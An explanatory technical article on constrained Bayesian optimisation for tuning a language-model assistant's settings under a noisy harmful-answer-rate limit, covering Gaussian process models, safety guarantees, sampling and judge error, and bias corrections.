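# Constrained Bayesian optimisation with noisy safety evaluations of learned systems

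## What does it mean to optimise a learned system under a noisy safety constraint?

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a system when each test takes a lot of time or money and gives a noisy result. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next test. Engineers use it to tune robot controllers, and web companies use it to tune ranking systems. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Vizier service, which uses the method, has optimised parameters for more than 70 million problems.

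In constrained Bayesian optimisation, the chosen setting must also meet a requirement that we can check only by testing. For a learned system (one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a language-model assistant or a classifier), the requirement is often a safety limit. For example, an assistant must not give harmful answers to more than a small share of requests.

### The problem and an example

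Call one choice of the adjustable settings a configuration, and write it $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the quantity to maximise, and let the safety value $g(x)$ be the amount by which the configuration stays inside the safety limit. A configuration with $g(x) \ge 0$ is feasible. The problem is then

$$\max_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \ge 0.$$

Nobody has a formula for $f$ or $g$. A trial of configuration $x_t$ in round $t$ yields two noisy readings,

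$$y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad z_t = g(x_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are measurement errors. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, illustrate this with a company that wants a cookie with as few calories as possible, provided that at least 95% of people like it. Each recipe goes to a panel of tasters. The panel gives an estimate of the share who like the cookie, and however many tasters the company hires, it remains an estimate.

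The problem has the same structure if we replace the cookie with a language-model assistant. Suppose the company running it can adjust two settings. One is the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The other is the strictness of a filter, a classifier that replaces an answer with a refusal when its predicted probability of harm passes a threshold. The company wants the highest average helpfulness grade while keeping the harmful-answer rate at or below 5%. In each round it picks a configuration, runs 400 test prompts through it and grades the answers. Here $g(x)$ is 5% minus the true harmful-answer rate. If 12 of the 400 answers are harmful, the measured rate is 3% and the reading $z$ is +2 percentage points; if 20 are harmful, $z$ is zero. The limit applies to the true rate, but near 5%, random variation in the prompts and answers typically moves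 the measured rate by about one percentage point.

Several teams have tuned real systems of roughly this kind. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) searched over temperature, four other generation settings and three system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to lower the share of harmful answers while keeping answers relevant. It used a genetic algorithm rather than Bayesian optimisation, on one small model and two prompts. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) left the model unchanged and searched over 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter modes. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (Barker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian optimisation on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The settings it tuned included the temperature and the choice of language model, and its objectives included helpfulness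 and "safety", defined as a low risk of false statements.

None of the three imposed a fixed limit. Abdulkadir's search minimised a weighted sum, with weight 0.4 on each of two attack success rates, 0.1 on harmful output for benign requests and 0.1 on delay, so a large enough gain in speed could offset more successful attacks. For example, a fall of 0.4 in normalised delay cancels a rise of 0.1 in one attack rate. A constraint rules out that exchange, and Abdulkadir expects a real deployment to treat the quantities separately, possibly as constraints.

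The best feasible configuration may also lie close to the limit. When d'Aloisio and colleagues gave harm-seeking prompts to four small models, harmfulness and relevance rose together (a rank correlation of 0.557 over 548 model-prompt pairs). Part of this correlation probably arises because the relevance measure compares the answer with the prompt, so a bare refusal scores lower. But if the pattern carries over to helpfulness, raising $f$ tends to push $g$ down towards zero, where an error of one point can make a feasible configuration look infeasible, or the reverse.

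### The loop

Bayesian optimisation repeats a short cycle:

1. Test a few configurations to get started. Stenger and colleagues recommend the number of settings plus four, so six for the assistant.
2. Fit a probability model of $f$, and another of $g$, to all readings so far.
3. Use the models to score every candidate configuration, and pick the one with the highest score. The scoring rule is the acquisition function.
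4. Run the trial, add its readings to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function balances exploitation (trying configurations with good predicted values) against exploration (trying configurations whose predictions are uncertain). One of the simplest rules scores a configuration by its predicted value plus $\beta$ times the uncertainty of that prediction. Increasing $\beta$ moves the search away from the best results so far and towards unexplored regions. With a constraint, the score must also reflect the probability that the configuration satisfies it.

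This computation is worthwhile only when trials are slow or expensive, as they usually are for language models. Barker and colleagues point out that each evaluation means running the system on many queries and grading every output, and that one pass may not be enough because most models answer the same query differently on different runs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five settings would take 100,000 evaluations.

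Choosing a final configuration when the budget runs out is trivial without noise. When evaluations are noisy, the best reading may be due to luck, so Stenger and colleagues advise choosing the tested configuration with the best predicted value under the model. A noisy constraint makes the choice harder because, as Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) observe in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, one may not know which of the tested configurations were feasible.

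### The Gaussian process

The usual model in step 2 is a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for each configuration. Before any data arrive, the user supplies a prior mean $m(x)$, the starting guess, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which says how strongly the values at two configurations vary together. A common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x'_j}{\ell_j}\right)^2\right).$$

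Here $\tau^2$ is the prior variance, and the lengthscale $\ell_j$ is how far setting $j$ must move before a result at the old value no longer helps predict the result at the new one. In practice the user estimates both from the data.

Suppose the company has tested $n$ configurations. Collect the safety readings in a vector $\mathbf{z}$ and the prior means at the tested configurations in $\mathbf{m}$. Let $\mathbf{K}$ be the matrix of kernel values between tested configurations, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each of them, and $s^2$ the variance of the measurement error. The updated (posterior) mean and variance at any configuration $x$ are

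$$\mu_n(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K} + s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{m}),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K} + s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

The first formula starts from the prior guess at $x$ and adds a weighted sum of the differences between each reading and the value the prior predicted for it. Tests close to $x$ get more weight, and noisier tests get less. The inverse matrix also prevents several tests at nearly the same point from counting as independent evidence about $x$.

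The second formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the tests reduce it. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, point out that the readings $\mathbf{z}$ do not appear in it. If the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the uncertainty therefore depends on where the tests took place and how noisy they were, and is the same whether the results were alarming or reassuring.

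A single trial of the assistant shows both formulas at work. Take a prior mean of zero (the company's first guess is that every configuration sits right at the limit), a prior standard deviation of 3 percentage points and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The trial gives 12 harmful answers in 400, a reading of +2. For the tested configuration, a close neighbour whose safety value has a prior correlation of 0.8 with it, and a configuration too distant to be related, the model then gives:

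| Configuration | Predicted safety value (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Probability of being feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | +1.8 | 0.95 | 97% |
| Close neighbour | +1.4 | 1.95 | 77% |
| Distant | 0 | 3.0 | 50% |

The prior lowers the estimate slightly, from the measured +2 to +1.8. A company that requires a 95% probability of meeting the limit would accept the tested configuration and reject its neighbour, even though the best guess for the neighbour is comfortably inside the limit.

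The formulas assume normally distributed errors, but counts of harmful answers are not exactly normal. Gelbart and colleagues therefore model their tasters' yes-or-no judgements directly, which means the closed-form formulas no longer apply and they have to approximate. With 400 prompts and rates around 5%, the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation, but it gets worse when only two or three harmful answers turn up.

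### Three kinds of guarantee

A method can guarantee safety in different senses. Let $\hat{x}$ be the configuration the optimiser finally recommends, $T$ the number of rounds, and $\delta$ a small probability of failure that the user picks.

- The final-choice guarantee says that the recommended configuration is feasible with a stated probability: $\Pr(g(\hat{x}) \ge 0) \ge 1-\delta$. Trials along the way may break the limit as often as they like. This is the requirement that Gelbart and colleagues place on a solution.
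- The every-trial guarantee says that, with a stated probability, no configuration tried during the search is infeasible: $\Pr(g(x_t) \ge 0 \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta$. It is the aim of SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 that most later work in this line builds on.
- The long-run guarantee limits the share of rounds with an infeasible trial to a chosen level $\alpha$. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, show that with noisy safety readings one can only hope to meet this limit with a stated probability, $\Pr\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[g(x_t) < 0] \le \alpha\right) \ge 1-\delta$. (The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for an infeasible trial and 0 otherwise.)

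The every-trial guarantee is much harder to provide than the final-choice guarantee. If the assistant goes through 30 rounds and each trial is feasible with probability 95%, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are feasible is about 21%. The long-run guarantee with $\alpha = 10\%$ would permit three infeasible trials in those 30 rounds. It limits the number of infeasible trials but not how badly they violate the constraint, so a trial with a harmful-answer rate of 6% counts the same as one with a rate of 40%.

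An every-trial guarantee implies the other two if the optimiser recommends a configuration it has tried. The long-run guarantee does not ensure a safe recommendation, because a search can keep its violations under 10% of trials and still recommend a configuration that violates the constraint.

Terms in the literature do not consistently match these distinctions. Stenger and colleagues use "constrained" Bayesian optimisation for methods that need only the final solution to be feasible, and "safe" Bayesian optimisation for methods that need every sample to be feasible. They place methods that allow up to a fixed number of failures in an intermediate class. Other authors call a method safe if it only limits the rate of violations.

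"Probability" also has different meanings across papers. For Gelbart and colleagues, it is the model's probability that $g(x) \ge 0$, like the 97% in the table, and its accuracy depends on the prior and the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) treats the true function as fixed, and the probability refers to the noise in the data. If one ran the whole search many times on the same system, the safety guarantee would fail in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the runs.

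### Offline trials and live trials

The guarantee needed depends mostly on who bears the consequences of a trial. The final-choice guarantee is enough if the company runs its 400 prompts in an isolated test, where a configuration with a harmful-answer rate of 8% produces 32 harmful answers that only the graders read. Such a trial may even be useful, since it helps to locate the limit. If the same configuration answers 400 comparable requests from real users, 32 people get a harmful answer, 12 more than the limit allows.

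One bad trial can wreck a robot and end the experiment, so it makes sense to require a guarantee that covers every trial, and an allowance of one violation in ten rounds is of little use. Some medical cases fall in between. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes a trial of a blood-pressure drug in which patients are treated one after another, and no treatment should do worse than standard care by more than a set tolerance. Since nobody can rule out every violation, the investigators accept them in 1% of the steps.

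Tuning entirely offline may not remove the need for the stronger guarantees, because an offline test can misestimate how much harm a configuration does on live traffic. Letham and Bakshy, then at Facebook, had good reason to try offline tuning, since a single live experiment on an internet service can need millions of samples. They replayed user sessions through a simulator under alternative settings of the News Feed ranking and compared the results with live tests of the same settings. The two were correlated, but the gap between them widened as settings moved away from the status quo, and the simulator tended to overstate effects. A test that ranks configurations correctly may be enough to optimise an objective, but checking a constraint also requires accurate values. An offline test could correctly show that configuration A is less harmful than configuration B without establishing whether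 A's rate on live traffic is 4% or 6%. Partly for this reason, Letham and Bakshy concluded that the simulator alone was not enough for the optimisation, and they combined it with live tests.

### What the proofs hold fixed

Any proof of safety needs assumptions, because measurements at a few configurations give no information about the others unless something relates them. The standard setting that Fiedler and colleagues analyse assumes that the function is "fixed, but unknown". The user also supplies at least one starting configuration known to be feasible, a limit on the noise, and a limit on how irregular the function is. The limit on irregularity may be a Lipschitz constant (the most that the value can change per unit of distance between configurations) or an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. Zhang and colleagues assume nothing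 about the shape of $g$ and tolerate some violations in return, but they still need a feasible starting configuration and a known bound on the noise.

The posterior formulas above also assume that the function is fixed. They don't include time, so a reading from round 1 counts as much as a reading of the same configuration from round 40. This is right as long as the configuration still behaves as it did. Abdulkadir ran a frozen copy of the model, but had in mind product teams that use a model as a managed service, where only the supplier can change the weights. If the supplier updates the model after round 20, the safety value of every configuration may change, and the 8,000 graded answers from the first 20 rounds would then describe a version of the assistant that is no longer in use.

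## How noisy are safety evaluations, and which errors does repetition remove?

A safety evaluation can give a wrong result even if nobody changes the assistant between rounds. Some of the error is random and averages out as the company tests more. The rest depends on which prompts the company uses and how it grades the answers, and repeating the same test may not reduce it.

### Sampling error

Suppose each answer is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others. Score a harmful answer 1 and a harmless one 0. The score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the measured rate over $n$ answers has a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of

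$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every test score. For a true rate of 5% and 400 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0475/400} = 0.0109$, or about 1.1 percentage points.

An error of that size matters close to the limit. A configuration with a true rate of 6% gives 24 harmful answers in 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of 20 or fewer is about 23.5%, so this infeasible configuration appears to meet the limit nearly one time in four. At a true rate of 8%, the chance falls to about 1%. Feasible configurations can also appear to fail: one with a true rate of 4% is measured above the 5% limit about one time in eight. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

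The noise also changes with the rate. On 400 prompts the standard error is 0.5 points at a rate of 1%, 1.1 at 5%, 2 at 20% and 2.5 at 50%. The Gaussian process formulas above used one noise variance $s^2$ for every trial. A common fix is to replace $s^2\mathbf{I}$ with a diagonal matrix that holds each trial's own estimate, $\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)/n$. These estimates are unreliable when counts are small. A trial with no harmful answers gets a variance of zero, so the model treats its measured rate as exact. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. A simple remedy is to add about two harmful and two harmless answers to the count before computing the rate and its variance, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee,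 Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does in its own intervals. Zero in 400 then becomes an estimate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.3 points.

Safety proofs usually need a limit on the noise that holds whatever the true rate is. The standard assumption is that the error $\eta$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Formally, $\mathrm{E}[e^{\lambda\eta}] \le e^{\lambda^2R^2/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. By a result called Hoeffding's lemma, a single 0/1 outcome minus its mean satisfies this with $R = 1/2$. The error of an average is a sum of $n$ such terms, each divided by $n$, and for independent terms the expectations multiply:

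$$\mathrm{E}[e^{\lambda\eta}] \le \prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{(\lambda/n)^2/8} = e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

Matching the exponents gives $R^2 = 1/(4n)$, so $R = 1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 400 prompts, $R$ is 2.5 percentage points, which equals the true standard deviation at a rate of 50% but is more than twice the true value at 5%. Using this $R$, the company would have to allow a margin of $R\sqrt{2\ln 20}$, or 6.1 points, to be 95% sure from one trial, so even a trial with no harmful answers would not prove a rate below 5%. An exact binomial calculation on the same data gives an upper limit of 0.7%, and confidence bounds designed for this kind of noise can close some of that gap.

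### What repetition removes

All this treats every prompt as a fresh random draw. In practice a company may write 400 prompts once and reuse them in every round, and then the different errors behave differently:

| Error | Same prompts again | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of answers | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Choice of prompts | Stays | Shrinks |
| Clustered prompts (variants of one another) | Stays | Shrinks if the new prompts come from new sources |
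| Systematic judge error | Stays | Stays |

To separate the answers from the prompts, let $p_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$ draws a harmful answer from a given configuration. The variance of the measured rate splits into two parts:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}}_{\text{answers}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}}_{\text{prompts}}.$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the error from random variation in a model's answers prediction noise, and the error from the choice of prompts data noise. Suppose 90% of possible prompts never draw a harmful answer and the other 10% do so half the time, for an overall rate of 5%. With one answer to each of 400 prompts, prediction noise contributes a standard error of 0.79 percentage points and data noise 0.75, for a combined 1.09. Running the same 400 prompts ten times would reduce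 prediction noise to 0.25 points but leave data noise at 0.75, so the total would fall only to 0.79. Collecting one answer to each of 4,000 different prompts would reduce the total to 0.34 with the same number of answers.

The split between answer noise and prompt noise depends on the temperature, one of the settings the company is tuning. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this can turn answer noise into prompt noise. In his example of a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions. Repeated runs of the assistant at temperature zero therefore agree with each other and look precise, but the choice of prompts still contributes the full 1.1 points of error.

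Published safety results sometimes include only the error that repeated runs can reveal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran an automated jailbreak test, which searches for text that makes a model drop its refusals, five times on 100 prompts. The safety rate had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points across runs. *The Safety Operator* (2026) also computes its intervals from repeated runs, and states that they cover randomness in generation on a fixed prompt set but not the choice of prompts.

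The same problem affects a whole search. Suppose the 400 prompts happen to be easy, so that a configuration with a true rate of 6% has a rate of 5% on them. Its readings then centre on 5% in every round. The Gaussian process assumes independent errors, so its posterior narrows around the wrong value as readings accumulate. Neighbouring configurations tend to fail on the same prompts and so share most of this error, which makes it look like part of the function $g$ rather than scatter. Any guarantee from the optimiser applies to the safety value on those 400 prompts, and extending it to users' requests takes a separate argument.

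Drawing 400 prompts at random from a much larger pool in each round turns the prompt error back into independent noise, and the guarantee then covers the pool. But when two configurations answer the same prompts, much of the prompt error cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang found, over many capability tests, that the remaining prompt noise is usually smaller than the answer noise, so averaging repeated answers can make comparisons several times more sensitive. This helps with the objective $f$, where the optimiser has to identify the better configuration. The constraint compares one configuration with a fixed number, so no prompt error cancels. It might therefore make sense to keep a fixed set of prompts for helpfulness and draw new ones for harm.

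Fresh prompts don't prevent the company from choosing a configuration that scored well by luck, though. If it tests 30 configurations that all have a true rate of 6%, about seven will have a measured rate of 5% or less. For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) classes ordinary Bayesian optimisation as a "best-effort" method, which may find good candidates but gives no formal guarantee about the one it selects.

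### Clustered prompts

Testers often write safety prompts in families, for example by wrapping one harmful request in ten disguises. An assistant that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others, so the ten prompts carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If each family has $m$ members and the outcomes of two members have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect,

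$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more scores vary when school mathematics problems share templates. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary error bars were about as wide in both cases, so with shared templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

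The correlation in Qiu's pilot data was about 0.74. If the assistant's 400 prompts came in 40 families of ten with that correlation, the standard error would be 3.0 points instead of 1.1, about the same as with 52 unrelated prompts. Harmful requests may well cluster less than mathematics problems. For coding tasks grouped by software project, the correlation was only about 0.04.

Miller's clustered standard error estimates the correlation within families from the test results. On one reading test, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. Estimating the correlation this way works poorly when there are few families. With ten templates, intervals that Qiu computed by resampling whole templates contained the true value only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation taken from earlier results did better, at 93% to 98%. A company halfway through a search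 has earlier results it can use for this.

### Judge error

Thirty rounds produce 12,000 answers, so the company will probably have a language model grade them. Suppose this judge flags a harmful answer with probability $s$ (its catch rate) and a harmless one with probability $a$ (its false-alarm rate). The expected reading is then

$$r = s\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

If a judge catches 60% of harmful answers and never raises a false alarm, a configuration with a true harmful-answer rate of 8% has an expected measured rate of $0.6 \times 8\% = 4.8\%$, just under a 5% limit. More testing makes the configuration more likely to pass wrongly. The measured rate is at or below 5% about 63% of the time with 400 prompts, and about 97% of the time with 40,000.

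False alarms instead raise the measured rate of harmful answers, and the effect is large because nearly all answers are harmless. A judge that catches every harmful answer but also flags 3% of harmless ones turns a true rate of 3% into a measured rate of 5.9%, and the optimiser rejects a feasible configuration.

Real judges both raise false alarms and miss harm. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured false-alarm rates from 3% to 90% across 20 model settings that graded conversations with AI companions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For Fanar without worked examples, the ratio was at least fourteen to one. Another judge's safety filter often made it refuse to grade violations, so many of them are missing from its results. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026)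 compared automated judges on 35,508 answers to Chinese safety questions and found none that was best at both catching harm and avoiding false alarms.

Even the wording of the judge's instructions affects the measured rate of harmful answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions, and the rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 73% of the variance in ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark to terms that involve the judge. A company that uses the same judge and wording in every round makes much the same error each time, so its readings will look consistent.

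When harm is rare, a judge's high agreement with humans is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers graded 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They agreed with it on 93% of the answers but counted 112 as unsafe, which implies that it had missed 13 harmful answers and raised one false alarm. If a judge passed 95% of an assistant's answers and 13% of those were harmful, its misses would outnumber all the answers it flagged. The share of misses is probably lower for an assistant that rarely does harm, so neither the 13% nor the 93% can be assumed to apply to it.

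### Correcting for the judge

A company that knows $s$ and $a$ can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\hat{r}-a}{s-a}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, since 1978. In the example, it turns 4.8% back into 8%. Lee and colleagues estimate $s$ and $a$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both humans and the judge have graded, and include the uncertainty of those estimates:

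$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_0}\right],$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the calibration set. In their simulations, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the resulting 95% intervals covered the truth about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it.

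The correction removes bias but adds noise. Even if the company knows $s$ and $a$ exactly, dividing by 0.6 increases the standard error in the example from 1.1 to 1.8 points. At low rates, the last term in the formula also matters because $(1-p)^2$ is close to one, so the calibration set should contain mostly harmless answers. For a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers, has a false-alarm rate of 1% and flags 5% of all answers, the allocation rule of Lee and colleagues gives about six harmless answers for every harmful one.

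It may be better to skip the judge and use the same number of human labels to grade a random sample of answers directly. At a true rate of 5%, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that the corrected estimate has lower variance than direct grading only if the judge is right on at least about 96% of both harmful and harmless answers, even if it grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met this condition. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly concludes that, in tests of whether a failure rate is below a limit, using the judge helps only when its catch rate is high and its false-alarm rate is low.

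Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the share of harmful answers changes, as long as $s$ and $a$ stay the same. This is useful in a search, where the harmful-answer rate differs between configurations by design, but $s$ and $a$ may differ too, which would make a single calibration set unreliable. Suppose the company calibrates at one configuration, where the judge catches 60% of harmful answers, and the optimiser then moves to a higher temperature, where harmful content is buried in rambling answers and the judge catches only 40%. A true rate of 7% is then measured as 2.8%, the correction raises this to 4.7%, and the optimiser accepts an infeasible configuration.

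James Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with two language models that answered biology questions. One judge, which had to recognise correct answers, had an $s-a$ of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but correcting with a shared calibration set made it appear 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely below zero. Calibration errors are multiplied by roughly $1/(s-a)$, so they have a much larger effect when the judge is weak.

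PPI++, the alternative that did best in his tests, uses human labels on each model's own answers. It starts from the harmful-answer rate in the labelled sample and adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones, with $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction right but put the difference at about 15 points instead of 4.8. It also needs new labels for every configuration, which adds up over 30 rounds. A company could compromise by using one calibration set for all configurations during the search, checking $s-a$ at a few that are far apart, and paying for human labels on the final candidate. This still assumes that the judge doesn't change during the search.

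### A search with noisy scores

Barker and colleagues used an acquisition function designed for noisy results to tune seven settings of the retrieval systems described earlier: the length, number and overlap of the retrieved passages, a relevance threshold, the temperature, the language model (four options) and the model that matches questions to passages (two options). They scored each trial on cost, response time, "alignment" (helpfulness) and "safety" (low hallucination risk), the last two from 0 to 100. To score safety, software splits each answer into single claims and checks them against the retrieved passages, so an accurate answer to a dangerous question could score very well.

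With four objectives, there is usually no single best configuration. The search is instead for the Pareto front, the set of configurations in which no objective can be improved without worsening another. Barker and colleagues measure progress by hypervolume, the volume of the region between the front and a worst acceptable point. They set that point at $2,000 per million queries, 20 seconds, and 50 on both quality scores. Their acquisition function, qLogNEHVI, ranks candidates by how much they are expected to increase the hypervolume. Because noise makes it uncertain which tested configurations belong to the front, qLogNEHVI averages over the values that are plausible under the Gaussian processes. A simpler version, qLogEHVI, treats the front as known.

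Both Bayesian methods were tested on two tasks. For the financial task, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about an accounting handbook of more than 1,000 pages, 30 for the search and 20 for a held-out check. The medical task had 43 questions for the search and another 43 for the check. Each search ran for 50 trials, with the first 20 spread evenly over the settings, and was repeated with five random seeds. Both Bayesian methods reached a larger hypervolume than random or evenly spread sampling on both the search and held-out questions, and the noise-aware version did better than the simpler one. On the financial task, the safest configuration scored 98.1 for safety at $585 per million queries, and the cheapest scored 81.6 at $91. Temperatures above 1.0 made all four scores worse. No configuration was optimal on both tasks.

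Every trial used the same search questions, so the prompt error stayed in the readings. Testing on held-out questions was a sensible way to expose it, but there were only 20 of them. The standard error of an average over 20 scores between 0 and 100 can be as large as 11 points, though for an average of 98 it can't exceed about 3. The gap between 98.1 and the cheapest configuration's 81.6 is probably real, but the 1.5 points between that configuration and the fastest (80.1) could easily be noise.

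The worst acceptable point is the closest thing to a safety limit, since safety was an objective and not a constraint. A configuration that scores below 50 adds nothing to the hypervolume, but the optimiser can still try it, and scores don't have to exceed 50 by a margin of error.

### Average harm and the chance of harm

A safety score of 98.1 is an average. Perhaps every answer contains a slightly doubtful claim, or perhaps one answer in 50 is entirely false. If $h$ is the harm done by an answer, a limit on average harm requires $\mathrm{E}[h] \le \mu$ and accepts either case. A chance constraint instead limits how often harm exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

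$$\Pr(h > \tau) \le \alpha.$$

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that meeting a limit on average harm does not guarantee meeting a limit on the probability that harm exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose harm is slightly more than $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$, and zero otherwise. The average is then slightly more than $\alpha\tau$, which satisfies any limit $\mu$ that is a little larger. For example, on a severity scale from 0 to 100, an assistant that gives answers of severity 60 to 8% of requests and harmless answers to the rest has an average of 4.8, which would pass a limit of 5.

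They apply this to fine-tuning, where training a model on a new task can weaken its refusals. Their method allows the log-probability of the desired safe answer to drop by more than a set amount on at most 5% of the safety examples. Gradient methods can't handle a count of violations, because it jumps from one value to the next, so they replace it with a ramp that never falls below the count. Keeping the ramp within the limit therefore keeps the count within it too. They report that the method outperformed seven earlier defences on three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters when half the training data was harmful. When small batches make the estimates noisy, they suggest tightening the limit by a buffer.

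A limit on the assistant's harmful-answer rate is already a chance constraint, because the average of a 0/1 harm score is the probability that an answer is harmful. A guarantee that the rate is within the limit therefore contains two probabilities. In "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of answers are harmful", the 5% is the limit on the rate itself, and the 95% reflects the company's uncertainty about that rate. Better measurement reduces only the uncertainty.

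A 0/1 score doesn't distinguish degrees of severity above the threshold. Advice on picking a lock may count the same as instructions for making a nerve agent. The company could add a second constraint for severe answers with a much lower limit, such as 0.1%, but 400 prompts give little information about rates that low. At a true rate of 0.1%, two tests in three find no severe answers. At 0.5%, five times the limit, about one test in seven still finds none.

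## How does the optimiser choose when it cannot tell which trials were safe?

If the company tests the assistant offline, an infeasible trial only uses up one round of the budget, so the optimiser can try configurations that may be infeasible. To score them, most methods for this setting build on an acquisition function called expected improvement.

### Expected improvement

Let $f^*$ be the best objective value found so far. A new configuration improves on it by $f(x)-f^*$ if that difference is positive, and by zero otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this quantity under the Gaussian process for $f$:

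$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathrm{E}[\max(0, f(x)-f^*)] = \sigma_f(x)\,[u\,\Phi(u)+\phi(u)], \qquad u = \frac{\mu_f(x)-f^*}{\sigma_f(x)}.$$

Here $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the predicted value and its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best helpfulness grade so far is 70 out of 100. A configuration with a predicted grade of 72 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 2.2 points. One with a predicted grade of 70 and a standard deviation of 6 has an expected improvement of 2.4. The second scores higher because any grade below 70 counts as zero improvement, so greater uncertainty raises the expected improvement.

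Schonlau, Welch and Jones added constraints in 1998. They set the improvement to zero whenever the new configuration is infeasible. If the model's errors about $f$ and $g$ are independent, the expectation splits into a product,

$$\mathrm{EI}_c(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\,\Pr(g(x)\ge 0), \qquad \Pr(g(x)\ge 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_g(x)}{\sigma_g(x)}\right),$$

where $f^*$ is now the best value among the feasible trials. If the first configuration above is feasible with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%, their scores become 1.8 and 1.2, and the order reverses.

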